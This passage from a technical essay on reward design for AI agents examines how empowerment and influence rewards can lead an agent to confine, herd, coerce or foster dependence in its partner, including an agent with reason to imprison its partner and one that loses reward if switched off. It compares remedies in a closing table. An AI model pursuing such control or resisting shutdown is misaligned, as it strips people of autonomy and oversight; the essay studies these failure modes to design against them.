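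None of this discourages herding. If a partner has a harmless fear of the agent, and the agent can't physically stop it, the partner has 2 bits of empowerment on every measure. With a reliability of 0.95, that partner is worth 1.51 to the agent, while one that ignores the agent is worth 1.00.

The sum also has to include everyone whose options the agent affects. Yang and colleagues weighted the user's and the bystander's empowerment equally, and they note that there is no ground truth about whom to favour. In one layout they examined closely, both people did better with this assistant than with one that acted at random, but the user did worse than with an assistant that served only the user. The method is also harder to apply with more bystanders, because the assistant has to know which actions each of them can take.

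### Rewarding the partner's influence over the agent

Salge and Polani prefer to reverse the channel, so that it runs from the partner's actions B to the agent's later sensor state Sᴬ:

reversed reward(r) = max over p(b) of I(B; Sᴬ | r)

A robot can raise this reward by adapting its own responses, and it gains nothing by taking control away from the person. Salge and Polani add that a person can learn a robot's reactions if they are consistent, and then use ordinary movements as gestures to direct it.

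In the yard, an agent with this reward loses no reward by handing over the key, as long as the partner can still call it. But the reward depends only on how consistently the agent responds to the partner, so an agent that always went left when the partner pointed right would earn as much as one that always went right.

One problem remains, because this reward also falls when the partner walks away. Suppose that a partner within earshot can send the agent to any of four places, or leave it where it is by saying nothing. These five outcomes give the agent a reward of 2.32 bits per step, and the reward is 0 when the partner is out of earshot. If a free partner has a 10% chance of leaving for good at each step, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can expect a total discounted reward of 12.2 bits. If the partner is shut in a pen within earshot, the total is 23.2 bits. The agent therefore has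 a reason to imprison its partner so that the partner can keep directing it.

An agent that can keep up with its partner could follow it instead, which is milder but may still be unwelcome. A radio that works at any distance would remove the reason to do either. The radio wouldn't help if the partner wants to switch the agent off for good, because being switched off also reduces the agent's reward to 0.

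### Counting only some of the influence

The designer could also keep the original direction but count only one of the two pathways to the partner's state. Van der Heiden and colleagues, for example, count only influence on the partner's next action.

This excludes the crudest kinds of control, but van der Heiden and colleagues acknowledge that the measure doesn't show whether the partner's reaction is good. They rely on the task reward to select useful reactions, which is reasonable when both agents share that reward but doesn't protect the partner when the two have different goals. The agent gets as much reward for influence from a partner that obeys threats as from one that takes advice equally often, and it still gains by being the partner's only supplier. The pen also keeps some indirect value, because an agent that has one can make more convincing threats.

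The designer could instead hold the partner's action fixed and measure what the agent can still change:

bypass influence(r, b) = max over p(a) of I(A; Sᴾ | r, with the partner's action set to b)

Guidance scores 0 on this measure, because pointing changes nothing once the partner's action is fixed. At the locked gate, the agent scores 1 bit if the partner pushes forward and 0 if it stays put. In the yard with the one-cell pen, the agent scores 1 bit when the partner heads for any of the seven cells outside and 0 when it intends to stay. If the partner chooses all eight cells equally often, the average is 0.875 bits. The ordinary influence reward is only 0.72 bits, because it treats the partner's choice as noise.

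Bypass influence would be a worse reward than the original, since the agent could earn it only by overriding the partner's choices. It is more useful as a penalty. If the designer rewards influence on the partner's actions and subtracts bypass influence, an agent that gives advice keeps its reward, while an agent that holds the key is penalised until it hands the key over. The penalty also applies to an agent that controls the partner's supply of batteries, if the record includes the partner's charge, because the agent determines whether a partner that visits a given depot finds a battery there. However, the penalty also applies to an agent that is able to carry a partner that can't walk, and it misses a threat unless the horizon is long enough to include what happens to a partner that disobeys.

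The designer has to set the partner's action in a simulation, rather than select records in which the partner took that action. If the partner always follows the agent, every record of it walking north comes from a moment when the agent pointed north, so the designer can't learn from those records what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

### Paying only for messages the partner can ignore

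The designer could go further and reward the agent only for influence through messages. This works best when the agent has no key, battery or other means of affecting its partner, so the partner can ignore messages it finds useless. The cooperative games in which agents influenced each other through messages fit this description fairly well.

A partner can't safely ignore a message from an agent that has other means of punishing it. The coercion tests in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) deliberately create this situation by letting one agent file binding reports against another and control its deadlines. In one experiment, repeated reports of delay trigger a formal review of the second agent's role. The researchers concede that no agent would realistically have so much authority. Still, a request to finish by noon is harder to ignore when it comes from the agent that files the reports. The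 designer therefore has to check everything the agent can do, including actions that earn no reward.

An agent that can only talk may also become harder to ignore over time. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who acts on an adviser's message with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. This is the reliability q of the earlier examples, except that it changes with use:

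next ε = (1 − δ) · ε + η · (1 − ε)

Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η is how much the latest message adds to it. Oberman gives the example of a driver who stops checking directions because they are usually right, and a year later can't reconstruct the route alone.

Oberman's adviser earns the person's approval and has no influence reward. Approval rises by α for each unit of reliance, but a message that builds reliance is slightly less useful, so it loses an amount c of approval at once. If reliance doesn't fade, building it pays only when the adviser's discount factor is above

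c / (αη + c)

With α = 1, c = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the threshold is 0.909. By Oberman's formula, an adviser with a discount factor of 0.95 would send 64 reliance-building messages to a person who at first ignored its advice, and then stop. By then the person would follow 47% of the advice.

An influence reward can make an agent keep sending reliance-building messages for longer. Suppose the agent earns the influence reward for four destinations instead of approval, with a weight of 1 and the same costs. When the partner's reliability is 0.5, one more message raises it by 0.005. That adds about 0.0088 bits to every later step, worth 0.17 in discounted reward, compared with a message cost of 0.1. The agent would keep sending messages until the reliability reached about 0.84. With a weight of 0.5, the gain from a message would be less than its cost at every reliability, so a lower weight on influence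 can protect the partner.

Checking messages one at a time doesn't help. Oberman shows that no message can change the person's behaviour by more than the current level of reliance, so every message passes a test set at that level, even as reliance rises. A limit the adviser can't alter works better, such as having the person make a fixed share of their decisions without seeing any advice. This caps how much power the person can lose from then on but doesn't undo earlier steering.

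Short relationships are another safeguard. In Oberman's example, if each session starts with no reliance, the adviser never builds any in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16. However, resetting the adviser's memory may not reset the person's trust. A person who starts each session with reliance at 0.6 could reach 0.65 after 15 rounds if the adviser tried to build it. Neither safeguard restores lapsed skills. Limiting influence also limits good advice, and resetting the adviser's memory erases useful knowledge of the person.

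Oberman measures the person's power by the outcomes they could guarantee whatever the adviser said, which is similar to the obstructed reading. On this measure, more reliance never increases a person's power and can reduce it, even if the advice is good. In the comparison of driving with advising, a partner that always followed advice kept its full 2 bits of empowerment because it could drop the habit. The results differ because Oberman's model assumes the person can't overrule the adviser on the occasions when they defer to it. The model also leaves out people who use advice to form a different plan of their own. A designer can test which assumption fits a partner by occasionally giving harmless but obviously bad advice and counting how often the partner follows it.

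### Forbidding particular acts

Guckelsberger and colleagues suggest that game designers who need predictable characters could define illegal behaviours as constraints on top of the policy. They left such rules out of their own experiments to see how rich the behaviour would be. Unlike a penalty, a ban can't be outweighed by any amount of influence reward. It can also reduce computation, since the agent has fewer actions to consider.

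The ban has to apply to the reward calculation as well as to the agent's behaviour. Suppose a rule forbids the agent to shut the gate on its partner, but the designer still computes the capacity as if the agent could open or shut it. The agent then earns 0.72 bits per step for a gate it may never shut, and it would lose that reward by giving up the key. If the designer removes shutting from the calculation too, the agent earns 0 bits for the gate and loses no reward by giving up the key.

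Bans cover only what their author has thought of. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, a rule against trapping people with boxes would not have covered the assistant that stood on the bystander's goal or the one that left a box where it was. A list of forbidden acts would also not stop the partner's skills from lapsing.

The designer could instead forbid an outcome, for example by requiring that the partner's empowerment with the agent withdrawn not fall below its level before they met. This would cover lapsed skills and lost suppliers, as long as the agent's model predicts them. But it wouldn't require the agent to free a partner that someone else had trapped, because that partner's empowerment was already 0.

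### Dropping the influence term

A designer may not need to repair the influence term if a simpler rule can serve the same purpose. In the dungeon companion, the term kept the character near the player, which a hard-coded rule might also do. Salge and Polani describe a physical robot that followed a person under such a rule, while its own empowerment steered it away from obstacles and a narrow passage. They also conjecture that, with a long enough horizon, a robot rewarded only for the human's empowerment would stay responsive and in working order so that it could help later. That is plausible, but empowerment is hardest to compute over long horizons.

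Shah and colleagues' linked pendulums show that an agent can help its partner without an influence reward. Giving the helper a stronger motor let the other pendulum get upright with a weaker motor.

An agent without an influence term no longer loses by handing over the key. It may not gain either, since the partner has 3 bits on the as-trained measure whether it holds the key, can ask for the gate to be opened, or is free but at risk of recapture. The designer would still need to give the obstructed measure some weight to make the agent prefer handing over the key.

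Removing the influence reward doesn't remove every reason for control. The assistants that Yang and colleagues trained had no such reward, yet they often disempowered bystanders, and Oberman's adviser builds reliance to gain approval. In another simulation by Shah and colleagues, 99 members of a flock of 100 acted to maximise the empowerment of the other, their leader. The leader gained empowerment and moved in the opposite direction to the rest, who aligned with each other and gave up their own freedom of direction. An agent that acts for one partner can therefore leave others, or itself, with less control.

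The influence reward can still be worth keeping when the agent cannot restrain its partner and both have the same goal, as in the hardest guidance task of van der Heiden and colleagues.

### Exits, refuges and rival suppliers

Changing the environment can reduce what the agent gains from control without the need to choose exactly the right weights. If the pen has a second gate that the agent can't shut and the partner can use as easily as the first, all four states score 1.50 on every measure. Giving the partner a spare key has the same effect and is probably easier than adding a gate.

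An independent supplier limits dependence in a similar way, but somebody has to keep it in business even when the agent's service is so good that the partner rarely needs an alternative. The designer also has to protect the supplier from the agent. A regular day without the agent's help would give the supplier some business, let the partner practise its skills, and remind the partner that it has a choice.

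Adding exits does little to reduce herding in open ground, where the partner can already go many ways. A refuge that the agent can't enter or block is more useful. If a frightened partner always runs to one refuge, where it would be a quarter of the time anyway, the agent can only drive it there or leave it alone. The agent still gains something from the partner's fear, but the influence reward falls to 0.56 bits, from 1.71 when the agent could choose the direction of flight.

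### How the remedies compare

In the table, a remedy "works" if it removes the agent's reward for that kind of control or makes that control less rewarding than no control.

| Remedy | Confinement | Herding | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the partner's empowerment, agent acting as trained | Stops caging, but rewards the power to recapture | Does not work against harmless fear | Does not work |
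| Add the partner's empowerment, agent withdrawn | Stops caging, but rewards the power to recapture | Does not work against harmless fear | Works if the horizon is long enough |
| Add the partner's empowerment, agent obstructing | Works, but discourages the agent from staying close | Does not work against harmless fear | Works, but gives no credit for help the agent could withhold |
| Reward the partner's influence over the agent | Agent can hand over the key, but may hold a partner that would leave | Works unless the agent drives a leaving partner back | Reduces the gain, but a dependent partner is less likely to leave |
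| Count only influence on the partner's actions | Works against physical restraint, but not threats | Does not work | Does not work |
| Penalise influence that bypasses the partner's choice | Works, but also penalises physical help | Does not work | Works for supply if the record includes what the partner receives |
| Reward only messages the partner can ignore | Works if the agent has no other means of control | Works against chasing, but not threats | Needs an outside limit on reliance or short sessions |
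| Forbid particular acts | Works for the acts on the list | Works for the acts on the list | Misses lapsed skills |
| Drop the influence term | Removes this reason, but not side effects of other goals | Removes this reason | Removes this reason, but approval can supply another |
| Add exits, refuges and rival suppliers | Works if the agent cannot close the exit | A refuge reduces the reward | Greatly reduces the reward if the supplier is independent |
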